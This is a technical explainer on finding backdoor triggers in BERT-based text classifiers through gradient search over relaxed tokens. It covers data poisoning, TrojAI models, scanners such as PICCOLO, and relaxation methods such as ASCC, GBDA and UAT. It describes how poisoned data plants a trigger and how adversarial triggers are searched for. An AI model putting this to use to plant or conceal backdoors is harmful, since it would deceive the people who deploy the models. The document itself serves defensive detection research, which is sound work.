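# Finding Backdoor Triggers in Text Classifiers by Gradient Search over Relaxed Tokens

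## Backdoored text classifiers and the search for their triggers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret feature, the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. In a text classifier (a model that labels text, for example marking a product review "positive" or "negative"), the trigger can be a character, a word or a phrase. It makes the model give the text containing it a label chosen by the attacker, called the target label. Many authors use "trojan" to mean "backdoor".

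Trigger inversion means trying to recover the trigger from the model alone. The person checking the model looks for a short piece of text that pushes many ordinary inputs to one label, and treats such a text as evidence that someone planted it. The best-known methods search by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. It repeatedly computes how a small change in each number would affect the error, then moves the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers it. Much of the difficulty of trigger inversion comes from the fact that words cannot be changed in small steps.

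### How poisoned training data plants a trigger

Suppose an attacker controls the training of a model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. She picks an odd word, say "cromulent", inserts it into a negative review such as "The strap broke on the second day", and changes the label to positive. She does the same to a fraction of the other negative reviews, mixes the altered copies with the clean training data, and trains the classifier in the usual way. Only the odd word explains the positive labels on the altered reviews, so the network learns to classify reviews containing it as positive regardless of the rest of the text. This is usually called data poisoning.

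"Cromulent" is a real example of a trigger, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planted in one of its sets of test models. NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*, the page that documents the set, reports that 5, 10 or 20 percent of the examples in the relevant class carried a trigger. NIST required at least 80 percent accuracy on the task and at least 95 percent on the triggered behaviour, so a model in this set can respond to its trigger more reliably than it classifies ordinary reviews.

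Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, write the attacker's training objective as a sum of two averages:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\ell\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x^*\sim \mathcal{D}^*}\;\ell\big(f(x^*;\theta),\,y^*\big), \qquad x^* = x\oplus t^*$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\theta$ its weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean data, $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the set of altered texts, $t^*$ is the trigger, $y^*$ is the target label, and $x\oplus t^*$ is the text $x$ with the trigger inserted. The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 1 percent. The first average keeps the model accurate on clean data, and the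 second trains it to predict $y^*$ when the trigger is present.

The second average also matters to the defender. Training has pushed it close to zero, so inserting the true trigger into negative reviews gives a very small loss towards "positive". Trigger inversion searches for a trigger that produces such a loss.

Attackers usually keep the trigger much shorter than the text around it so that it is harder to notice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which draws on several years of building backdoored models, describes a trade-off in choosing the trigger's wording. A string of random words rarely activates the backdoor by accident, but a reader is likely to notice it. A common phrase is less noticeable but may also appear in text written by someone who didn't mean to activate the backdoor.

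### What the defender has to work with

The typical setting is a download or a purchase. Somebody else trained the model, and the buyer wants to check it before putting it to use. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender has full access to the model, weights included, and can therefore compute gradients through it. She also has a small set of clean texts. Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *PICCOLO*, work from the same assumptions and put the number at up to 20 sentences per label. (The two papers come from largely the same group at Purdue and Rutgers, and the two scanners they describe are the best known in this area.)

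She does not know the trigger or the target label, has no poisoned examples, and does not even know whether there is a backdoor. This differs from run-time filtering, where a program inspects each incoming text and tries to remove or reject suspicious words. Such a filter sees the trigger when the attacker uses it, but a scanner has to judge the classifier before then.

A candidate trigger's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of samples from other classes that it moves to the target label. With only 20 sentences, the ASR can change only in steps of five percentage points.

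### Kinds of trigger, and the models that researchers test on

Triggers differ in which inputs they affect. A universal trigger sends texts from all other classes to the target label, while a label-specific trigger works only on texts from one victim class. With two labels this makes no practical difference, since each target leaves only one other class to flip. With more labels, a search for label-specific triggers has more cases to cover. For six classes, it has 30 ordered pairs of victim and target to try, while a search for universal triggers has six target labels.

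Some triggers also depend on position, working only in the first half of a text or only in the second. A defender who inserts the right word in the wrong half will see nothing unusual, so a scanner needs to try more than one position. Other attacks have no fixed wording and use a sentence structure or a style of paraphrasing as the trigger. Searching for a particular string is much less suited to finding these.

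Most of the models on which researchers have tried these methods come from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. It ran as a series of competition rounds. In each round NIST released a set of trained models with the answers attached, kept another set on its own servers, and scored the competitors' software on the hidden models through a public leaderboard. The first four rounds dealt with images. The organisers' *Round9 is Live on the Leaderboard* (2022) gives the tasks of the text rounds that followed:

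| Round | Task | Training models | Test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (March 2021) | Sentiment of reviews | 1,656 | 504 |
| 6 (April 2021) | Sentiment of reviews | 48 | 480 |
| 7 (May 2021) | Named entities | 192 | 384 |
| 8 (September 2021) | Extractive question answering | 120 | 360 |

A named-entity model finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, a place or some other type. An extractive question-answering model selects the part of a passage that answers a question. The triggers depend on the task. In round 7, every trigger is label-specific and makes the model label one entity type as another, and the "local" triggers affect only the words next to them. In round 8, a trigger may work only when it appears in the question rather than the passage.

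Rounds 5 and 6 have the same task but different triggers. Round 5 uses single characters such as "^", words such as "cromulent", and meaningful phrases such as "I watched an 8D movie." Liu and colleagues report that some of these phrases are more than 30 words long. Round 6's phrases are strings of random words, such as "needfully innumerably mostly irregardless fast". For round 5, NIST tested each trigger on 100 clean models to make sure it did not shift the sentiment of a review by itself. Without this check, a word like "dreadful" could be mistaken for a backdoor in any competent sentiment model.

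In round 5, some nominally clean models ended up with a trigger in them during packaging, so correctly flagging one of them counts as a false alarm. NIST lists 158 of these contaminated models in the training set and 47 in the test set, and recommends ignoring round 5 in favour of round 6. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the round 6 test set has 480 models, half of them poisoned.

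### From image patches to inverted text

The idea of inverting triggers comes from work on images, especially Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. A typical image trigger is a small patch, such as a coloured square stuck on a traffic sign. As *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse searches for a patch by adjusting two sets of numbers, a mask that sets how much of each original pixel to replace and a pattern that supplies the replacement values. Gradient descent adjusts both so that the classifier assigns pictures with the patch to a chosen label, while keeping the $L^1$ norm of the mask (the sum of its values) low so that the patch stays small. The procedure runs once for each label, and a label is suspect if its patch is unusually small compared with the others.

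This works because pixel values can change by small amounts. The network is differentiable with respect to the image, so the gradient gives a useful direction in which to change each pixel, and the patch can shrink smoothly too.

For text, the corresponding quantity is the inversion loss. Given a candidate trigger $t$ and a candidate target label $y$, it is the average cross-entropy towards $y$ when $t$ is added to the clean samples $\mathcal{D}'$:

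$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t,\,y)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}'}\;\ell\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y\big)$$

This is the second half of the attacker's objective, except that the defender adjusts the trigger instead of the weights, which stay fixed. Since he does not know the target label, he minimises the loss for each label in turn. A sentiment model therefore needs two searches, one for a phrase that makes the model classify 20 negative reviews as positive, and another for a phrase that makes it classify 20 positive reviews as negative.

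Papers differ slightly on which samples to include in the average. Shen and colleagues average over the whole clean sample. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) leaves out texts whose true label is already $y$. This seems better, because those texts have a low loss whatever the candidate trigger is, so including them makes every candidate look more effective. For a label-specific trigger, the average has to cover only the victim class, or the texts that the trigger was never meant to affect will hide its effect.

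### Two premises behind a verdict

A search of this kind returns a best string for every label, whether the model is clean or backdoored, so the result can't show whether a model is backdoored without a standard for comparison. Shen and colleagues derive this standard from two assumptions. Here, $\hat t_y$ denotes the best trigger that the search finds for label $y$.

The first assumption compares labels within one backdoored model. The true target label should give a far lower loss than any other:

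$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(\hat t_{y^*},\,y^*)\;\ll\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(\hat t_{y},\,y)\qquad\text{for every } y\neq y^*$$

The second compares models. The lowest loss over all labels should be far lower in a backdoored model than in a clean one:

$$\min_y \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}^{\text{backdoored}}(\hat t_y,\,y)\;\ll\;\min_y \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}^{\text{clean}}(\hat t_y,\,y)$$

If the first holds, the search identifies the target label. If the second holds, a single cut-off on the loss is enough to separate clean models from backdoored ones, which is how Shen and colleagues detect backdoors.

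Both are assumptions, and the attacker's training objective supports only half of each. It gives a good reason to expect a very low loss for the planted trigger at the planted label, but no reason to expect a high loss anywhere else. Nobody trained the clean model to keep the same label whatever phrase is inserted, and a sentiment model in particular is supposed to respond to words. Liu and colleagues remark that with a long enough trigger, an optimiser easily finds words that flip every sample, even in a clean model. Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI. A related score also did badly in a more recent test. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tried ranking candidates by the classifier's margin in a sentiment task with the planted trigger "Tell me seriously", and the true phrase ranked only 1,892nd.

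A second gap in the reasoning from the attacker's objective is that it concerns the lowest loss any string can reach, while a scanner measures only the lowest loss its own search reaches. If the search stops at a string whose loss is much higher than the trigger's, a backdoored model will look clean. How well the search can work depends on the steps that turn the text into a label.

### Where the gradient stops

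Liu and colleagues trace the sentence "She has poor judgements" through a classifier built on BERT, a widely used transformer language model. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. "Judgements" becomes two tokens, "judgement" and "s". Each token has an identification number; "judgement" is 21261 and "s" is 1116. BERT adds a special classification token at the front, for a total of six tokens.

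The model then uses each number to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places tokens with similar meanings near one another. The sentence is now a grid of six rows and 768 columns. The transformer adds information about word order and mixes the rows, so that each output row reflects its context as well as its own token. A small classifier reads the output row of the special token, which serves as a summary of the sentence, and returns the label "negative". (Models of the GPT family use the row of the last token for the same purpose.)

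In the round 5 models, NIST kept the language model fixed and trained only the classifier on top of it, a small recurrent network. The backdoor must therefore be entirely in the classifier. The search still has to go through the language model, because the defender is looking for the trigger words.

Every step from the grid of embeddings to the label is smooth, so the gradient can pass back from the label to the embeddings. It cannot continue back to the tokens, for two reasons that Shen and colleagues distinguish. First, a trigger is a choice of tokens from a list, so it cannot be changed in small steps. Token 21262, for example, is a different vocabulary entry from "judgement", not a slightly altered version of it. Second, the table lookup blocks the gradient. The gradient shows how the loss would change if any of the 768 numbers in a row changed slightly, but it cannot pass through the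 lookup to the number that selected the row. The table also has no rows for fractional token numbers such as 21261.5.

Without gradients, a search has to try candidate triggers one by one. The common version of BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are $30{,}522^m$ possible triggers of $m$ tokens. Testing every single-token trigger on 20 samples takes about 610,000 classifications per label, which is feasible, but testing every pair takes nearly 19 billion. Even a one-word trigger may be several tokens long. "Immensity", the planted trigger of one round 6 model, splits into "im", "men" and "sity", so it is one of about $2.8\times10^{13}$ three-token sequences. Shen and colleagues search for ten-token triggers, of which there are about $7\times10^{44}$.

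The trigger's length poses a separate problem. An image scanner can begin with a large patch and let gradient descent shrink it, but Liu and colleagues see no easy way to do the same with a phrase, because words can only be removed whole. A text scanner has to choose a number of positions before it starts, without knowing how many the attacker used. It then needs a continuous stand-in for the token at each position, called a relaxation, so that it can search using gradients.

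## Ways to turn discrete tokens into continuous variables

The table lookup that blocks the gradient has an exact substitute. Liu and colleagues write each token as a one-hot vector, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, a 1 at the token's own number and 0 everywhere else. In their example "way" is token 2126, so its vector has 30,522 entries and the only 1 is at entry 2126. Multiplying a token vector $t$ by the embedding table $M$ gives

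$$t\,M=\sum_{j=1}^{V}t_j\,e_j$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $e_j$ is row $j$ of the table, the embedding of token $j$. For "way", every term except one is zero, and the product is exactly the row that the lookup would have returned. A classifier rewritten like this therefore gives every real text the same label as before.

Unlike the lookup, the product also accepts vectors that are not one-hot. A vector with 0.7 at "way" and 0.3 at "road" gives seven tenths of one embedding plus three tenths of the other. It also lets the gradient through. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, the chain rule gives

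$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial t_j}=e_j\cdot g$$

One backward pass thus computes, for each of the 30,522 tokens, how the loss would change if that token's weight increased slightly. The methods below differ mainly in which vectors they let the search use.

### Free embedding vectors

The loosest relaxation ignores the vocabulary. It adds $m$ extra rows to the grid of embeddings and lets gradient descent change all 768 numbers in each of them:

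$$\min_{v_1,\dots,v_m\in\mathbb{R}^{768}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}'}\;\ell\big(f(e(x),v_1,\dots,v_m;\theta),\,y\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embeddings of the clean text, which stay fixed. The search is easy to run, but the embedding it finds usually doesn't match a real word. For the round 6 model with the trigger "immensity", Liu and colleagues report an embedding that flipped the classification of all 20 sentences. The closest real word, "lankan", flipped a quarter of them. BERT's tokens are only about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, and nothing in the formula keeps the search near any of them.

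Research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) often restricts where the vector can lie. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes two restrictions. One keeps the vector inside a ball around the original word's embedding, $\lVert v-e_{\text{orig}}\rVert_2\le\epsilon$. The other keeps it inside the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the embeddings of all permitted substitutes.

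Neither the ball nor the box works well for triggers. The defender adds a new word instead of altering an old one, so the ball has no natural centre. A box can contain the whole vocabulary, but Dong and colleagues point out that its unnecessary volume can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Weighted averages of real tokens

A tighter choice is the convex hull of the token embeddings, which contains every weighted average of them and nothing else. The vector at position $i$ is

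$$v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{V}a_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{V}a_{ij}=1$$

A one-hot row of weights gives a real token, and any other row gives a blend. Changing the weights directly by gradient descent could make some of them negative or spoil their sum, so both Dong and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use a softmax. The search adjusts unrestricted scores $w_{ij}$, and the softmax turns them into valid weights:

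$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}$$

The divisor $\lambda$ is the temperature, which defaults to 1. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 5, the weights are more even, at about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. At temperature 0.2, the first token has a weight of about 0.993, because dividing by a small number widens the differences between the scores and the exponential function widens them further.

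Finite scores never produce exactly one-hot weights, and getting close is harder with a large vocabulary. If all other tokens score 0, a token needs a score of about 6.8 to reach a weight of 0.99 in a vocabulary of ten tokens, but about 14.9 in a vocabulary of 30,522. Halving the temperature halves both scores.

A very low temperature might therefore seem the obvious choice. The gradient with respect to a score shows the difficulty:

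$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{a_{ij}}{\lambda}\Big(e_j\cdot g-\sum_{k}a_{ik}\,e_k\cdot g\Big)$$

A token with almost no weight has almost no gradient, even if it is the right one. Once a single token has nearly all the weight, its gradient also disappears, because the two terms in the brackets become equal. Plain gradient descent then hardly moves, even if that token is a poor choice. Shen and colleagues deal with this by lowering the temperature in stages (dynamic bound-scaling).

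The hull is smaller than the free embedding space, but searching it takes about forty times as many variables, because each position needs 30,522 scores instead of 768 coordinates. The resulting vector still has only 768 coordinates, so many different sets of weights can produce the same blend. The classifier receives only the blend, so the token with the largest weight may not be the one that best explains the blend's effect.

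### ASCC: penalising blends

Dong and colleagues developed Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC) to train classifiers that resist synonym substitution. Each word has a list of substitutes with similar meanings, on the order of ten according to Shen and colleagues. ASCC searches the convex hull of the substitutes' embeddings for the blend that most increases the classifier's loss. It searches for all the words in the text jointly, then trains the classifier on the blended text.

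A blend that raises the loss is of limited use if no real substitute resembles it. ASCC therefore adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\max_{w}\;\mathcal{L}\;-\;\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(a_i),\qquad H(a_i)=-\sum_{j}a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the text and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy is zero for a one-hot vector and 2.3 for an even blend of ten words, so a larger $\mu$ favours weights closer to one-hot.

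The penalty helped in the original setting, where Dong and colleagues trained a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews and attacked it with PWWS, which replaces words one at a time in order of importance. The network classified 61.6 percent of the attacked reviews correctly without the penalty and 75.7 percent with $\mu=10$. Raising $\mu$ to 15 improved this to 78.3 percent but lowered accuracy against a genetic-algorithm attack from 78.2 to 76.1 percent. Their explanation is that too strong a penalty prevents the search from finding blends difficult enough to be useful for training.

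A recurrent network trained with ASCC, which uses the hull, kept 79.0 percent accuracy under the genetic attack, against 64.7 percent for a method using boxes and 20.1 percent for one using balls, both looser spaces than the hull. The methods differ in more than the shape of the space, but the comparison suggests that a tight hull around a few synonyms approximates real substitutions well. It did not include a hull around a whole vocabulary.

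Shen and colleagues needed such a hull when they adapted ASCC to trigger inversion as a baseline for their own scanner. The adapted search minimises the loss towards the candidate target label and adds the entropy penalty, where ASCC had maximised the loss and subtracted it:

$$\min_w\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}\;+\;\frac{\mu}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(a_i)$$

They replaced the synonym lists with the full dictionary, used ten trigger positions, and kept $\mu=10$ as the original paper recommends. With a larger vocabulary, the same $\mu$ can produce a larger penalty. An even blend of 30,522 tokens has an entropy of 10.3, so the penalty is about 103, whereas the cross-entropy is only 4.6 even when the target class has a probability of 1 percent. However, the gradient of the entropy is zero at an exactly even blend, so the penalty can have little effect at the start of a search and a very large one later.

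This would fit what Shen and colleagues saw on one backdoored question-answering model. The loss fell quickly while the weights still blended tokens, and then the penalty forced them towards a one-hot vector with a high loss. A penalty tuned for the full vocabulary might have done better, so the experiment may understate how well ASCC's approach can work.

### GBDA: random noise in the scores

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which treats the softmax weights as probabilities. GBDA searches for a distribution whose random draws are likely to fool the classifier, whereas earlier attacks mostly searched for a single text. It stores the distribution as a matrix of scores with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. With a 30,522-token vocabulary,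 a ten-token text needs 305,220 scores.

To draw a token from one row, it is enough to add independent random noise $g_{ij}$ to each score and take the largest total. If the noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution (which one can generate as $-\ln(-\ln u)$ from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1), each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. Taking the largest total is a hard choice, though, and gives the search no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax replaces it with another softmax:

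$$\tilde a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((w_{ij}+g_{ij})/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp\big((w_{ik}+g_{ik})/\lambda\big)}$$

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains that samples become one-hot as the temperature approaches zero and uniform as it goes to infinity. The classifier receives the weighted sum of token embeddings $\sum_j\tilde a_{ij}e_j$.

Such a sample is still a point in the convex hull, but the noise affects which points the search visits. At a low temperature, nearly every sample lies close to a single token, and that token varies between draws. A low-loss point between tokens therefore does little to reduce the average loss unless the nearby tokens also have low loss. At a high temperature, the samples are again blends of many tokens, and most of this benefit disappears.

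GBDA's full objective has two additional terms:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\Big[\ell_{\text{adv}}(\tilde a)+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde a)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde a)\Big]$$

The adversarial loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ reaches zero once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a chosen margin. NLL is the negative log-likelihood under a language model, which is lower for fluent text. The term $\rho$ measures how far the meaning has moved from the original text $x$. The coefficients $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ weight the NLL and $\rho$ terms and are not temperatures. The similarity term has no obvious counterpart in a trigger search, because there is no original trigger to compare with.

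Guo and colleagues start by giving the original token at each position a score of 12 or 15 and every other token a score of 0. With BERT's vocabulary, the original token then has a probability of about 84 or 99 percent. They run 100 optimisation steps with ten random samples in each, then draw real token sequences from the optimised distribution, up to 100 times, until one fools the classifier. Repeated draws are necessary because the smooth loss is only an approximation, and some draws fail even when it is low. The attack reduced a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1 to 2.5 percent and took about 20 seconds per text.

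In those tests, GBDA worked on one text at a time and could change any word in it. A trigger has to be a single short string that works in many texts, which is harder to find. Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA to search for triggers by inserting trainable token vectors into all the clean sentences and optimising them jointly. On the "immensity" model, they searched for three adjacent tokens. The strongest results were "im", "van" and "duty", which together had an ASR of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the planted trigger. The first token was correct, but GBDA does not require adjacent tokens to form a word. PICCOLO avoids this problem by searching over whole words.

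Researchers still use GBDA. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it among the methods relevant to a competition on finding planted triggers. *SPARTA* (2025) uses it as a baseline for attacking models that mark the part of an image a text refers to. Finding suitable settings for that task took about 31 hours on 24 Nvidia A100 processors, and the best learning rate was 0.05 instead of the original 0.3. A scanner that has to examine hundreds of unfamiliar models could not repeat this tuning for each one.

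### Swapping real tokens with a gradient estimate

A search can also use gradients while keeping a real token at every position. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) did this for single characters, to find small edits that make a classifier fail. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to short strings that change the label of many different inputs. The method is often abbreviated to UAT. The paper calls these strings triggers, although nobody had planted them in the models.

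Suppose position $i$ now holds token $a$, and the search considers replacing it with token $b$. The Taylor expansion of the loss around the present embedding is

$$\mathcal{L}(e_b)=\mathcal{L}(e_a)+(e_b-e_a)\cdot g+\tfrac12(e_b-e_a)^{\top}H\,(e_b-e_a)+\cdots$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $e_a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves an estimate of the change:

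$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{a\to b}\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot g$$

HotFlip derives the same estimate from the one-hot vectors. Replacing $a$ with $b$ subtracts 1 from entry $a$ and adds 1 to entry $b$, so the estimated change is $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial t_b-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial t_a$. This equals $e_b\cdot g-e_a\cdot g$ by the chain rule above.

Since $e_a\cdot g$ is the same for every candidate, the search only has to find the token with the lowest $e_b\cdot g$. That takes 30,522 dot products per position, or about 23 million multiplications. Wallace and colleagues found that this took less computation than a single forward pass through any of the models they tested.

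UAT starts with a neutral string such as "the the the" and adds it to a batch of inputs. It computes the average gradient towards the target label, uses it to pick the $k$ most promising tokens at each position, and measures the actual loss of those candidates on the batch. It keeps the best and repeats with new batches. On a sentiment model it found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) criticises such strings as ungrammatical and easy to detect with simple heuristics. This is a drawback for an attacker, but a defender looking for evidence of a backdoor does not need fluent text.

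The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is not a small change. For example, if the loss varies along one direction as $(x-1)^2$ and the current token is at $x=0$, the slope there is $-2$. For a token at $x=1$, the estimate predicts a fall of 2, but the actual fall is 1. For a token at $x=3$, it predicts a fall of 6, but the loss rises by 3. The estimate ranks the token at $x=3$ first because it extrapolates the slope at $x=0$. It therefore tends to favour tokens with long embedding vectors in the right direction, for which it is least reliable because its error tends to grow with distance.

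Changing several tokens together causes a related problem, because each gradient describes the effect of changing one position while the others stay fixed. If two words flip the label only in combination, neither may look promising alone.

Measuring the real loss of several candidates corrects many of these errors. In the one-dimensional example, a search that tested its top two candidates would reject the token at $x=3$. Wallace and colleagues report that increasing the number of candidates tested, $k$, greatly improved their results. They used $k=20$ for word-level sentiment models. Beam search, which keeps several partial strings in parallel, helped little for classification.

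Shen and colleagues set $k=1$ when they used UAT as a baseline, so it had no other candidates to choose from when the estimate was wrong. They saw its loss jump up and down on the question-answering model where ASCC had also failed, and they attribute this to a rugged loss surface that makes local estimates misleading. That is plausible, but setting $k=1$ probably made the problem worse.

### Returning to real text

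A continuous search is only useful for trigger inversion if its result can be converted to text. The usual method for a free embedding is to choose the token with the nearest embedding at each position. This takes 30,522 distance calculations per position and no runs of the classifier. But as the "lankan" example shows, the nearest token can lack most of the vector's effect.

The simplest way to convert softmax weights back to tokens is to choose the token with the largest weight in each row. This takes very little compute and works well if the weights are close to one-hot. But if the largest weight is only 0.05, the chosen token makes up just a twentieth of the blend that the classifier responded to.

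Testing several of the top tokens at each position improves the chance of finding a trigger that works. Liu and colleagues do this with their version of GBDA, trying the top $K$ tokens at each position individually and in combination. With $K=10$, three positions give 1,000 full combinations, which take 20,000 classifications to test on 20 sentences. Ten positions give ten billion combinations. The search also requires the correct tokens to be on the lists, and on the "immensity" model, no combination from the three top-ten lists had an ASR above 0.7.

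Random draws from the learned distribution avoid this explosion but may miss a good combination. Testing 100 draws on 20 sentences takes 2,000 classifications, regardless of the number of positions.

For ten trigger positions and BERT's 30,522 tokens, the approaches compare as follows:

| Search space | Variables | Constraint | Cost of returning to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free embeddings | 7,680 coordinates | None | 305,220 distance calculations |
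| Convex hull with softmax | 305,220 scores | Weights are non-negative and sum to 1; ASCC also penalises even blends | One scan for the largest weights, or up to $K^{10}$ combinations to test |
| Gumbel-softmax | 305,220 scores | Same as the hull, with noisy samples that approach one-hot at low temperature | Up to 100 random draws to test in GBDA, or up to $K^{10}$ combinations |
| Real tokens (HotFlip, UAT) | 10 discrete choices | Every position always holds a real token | None, but each round needs 305,220 dot products and tests of the best candidates |

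Even a sequence of real tokens can change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a search produces "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the classifier receives different embeddings from those in the search. They found such errors in about 2 percent of tokens, with little effect on the attack, and calculated all their accuracy figures after retokenizing the text. For models that use word pieces, UAT retokenizes the text after each replacement. A scanner also needs to measure a trigger's ASR after retokenizing its text, because an attacker supplies text and cannot choose how the tokenizer divides it.

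## Why a relaxed solution can be wrong about real tokens

A continuous search minimises the loss over a relaxed space, which contains the real token sequences and many other points. The other points make gradient descent possible, but the lowest loss may lie at one of them. The relaxation gap is the difference between the lowest loss over real token sequences and the lowest loss over the relaxed space.

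### The relaxed minimum as a lower bound

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all real sequences of $m$ tokens, each written as its embeddings, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the relaxed space, for example the convex hull at each of the $m$ positions. With the target label and the clean samples fixed, both use the same loss $\mathcal{L}$. The gap is

$$\Delta\;=\;\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(t)\;-\;\min_{v\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}(v)$$

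It can never be negative. Let $t^\star$ be the real sequence with the lowest loss. Then

$$t^\star\in\mathcal{T}\subseteq\mathcal{R}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_{v\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}(v)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}(t^\star)\;=\;\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(t)$$

The same argument applies whenever one space contains another. The space of free embeddings contains the hull, so its lowest loss is no higher than the hull's, and its gap is at least as large.

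A low relaxed loss does not show that a real trigger exists. If a scanner finds a blend of tokens with a loss of 0.001, the relaxed minimum is at most 0.001, but the best real trigger could still have a loss of 0.002 or of 5.

A high relaxed minimum would be more useful. If no point in the hull had a loss below 3, no real sequence of that length would either, and the defender could rule out a working trigger for that label. Integer programming solvers use relaxations this way. Their relaxed problem is often a linear program, which they can solve to a proven minimum.

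The loss of a transformer is not convex, and gradient descent on it may stop at a local minimum. If the search stops at $\hat v$, the defender knows only that

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat v)\;\ge\;\min_{v\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}(v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(t)\;\ge\;\min_{v\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}(v)$$

These two facts do not determine whether $\mathcal{L}(\hat v)$ is above or below the best real loss. A search can get stuck at a loss of 3 even when a planted trigger has a loss of 0.01.

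Measuring the loss on real text avoids this problem. If a phrase has a loss of 0.05 after tokenization, then a trigger at least that good exists, although this doesn't establish whether anyone planted it.

### An example with three tokens

A very small model is enough to produce both a false alarm and a missed backdoor. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with one-dimensional embeddings $-1$, $1$ and $3$. The trigger has one position, and $z$ is the weighted average of the embeddings there. The two models have these losses towards the target label:

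$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(z)=z^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoored}}(z)=\min\big(z^2,\;0.02+4|z-3|\big)$$

| Point | $z$ | Loss in the clean model | Loss in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token $a$ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token $c$ (the planted trigger) | 3 | 9 | 0.02 |
| A blend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a single sample, a loss of 0.02 means the target label has a probability of 98 percent, and a loss of 1 means it has a probability of 37 percent. Only $c$ in the backdoored model is a working trigger.

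The search starts with equal weights, so $z=(-1+1+3)/3=1$, where the slope of the loss is 2 in both models. At temperature 1, the softmax gradient from the previous section is $-\tfrac43$ for the score of $a$, 0 for $b$ and $+\tfrac43$ for $c$. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the score of $a$ and lowers the score of $c$, the true trigger. With small steps, the search settles at $z=0$, where the weights are about 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14.

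The search gets exactly the same numbers from both models throughout, because their losses differ only where $z$ is above about 2.0 and the search stays between 0 and 1. To reach $c$ from the starting point, the search would first have to climb from a loss of 1 to about 4.

The final loss is 0 in both models, so the clean model looks backdoored. Projection then replaces the blend with a real token. The point $z=0$ is equally far from $a$ and $b$, and $a$ has the largest weight. Either token has a loss of 1, so after projection the backdoored model looks clean and the search has missed $c$. Testing the three tokens one by one would have distinguished the models, because the lowest loss is 1 in the clean model and 0.02 in the backdoored model.

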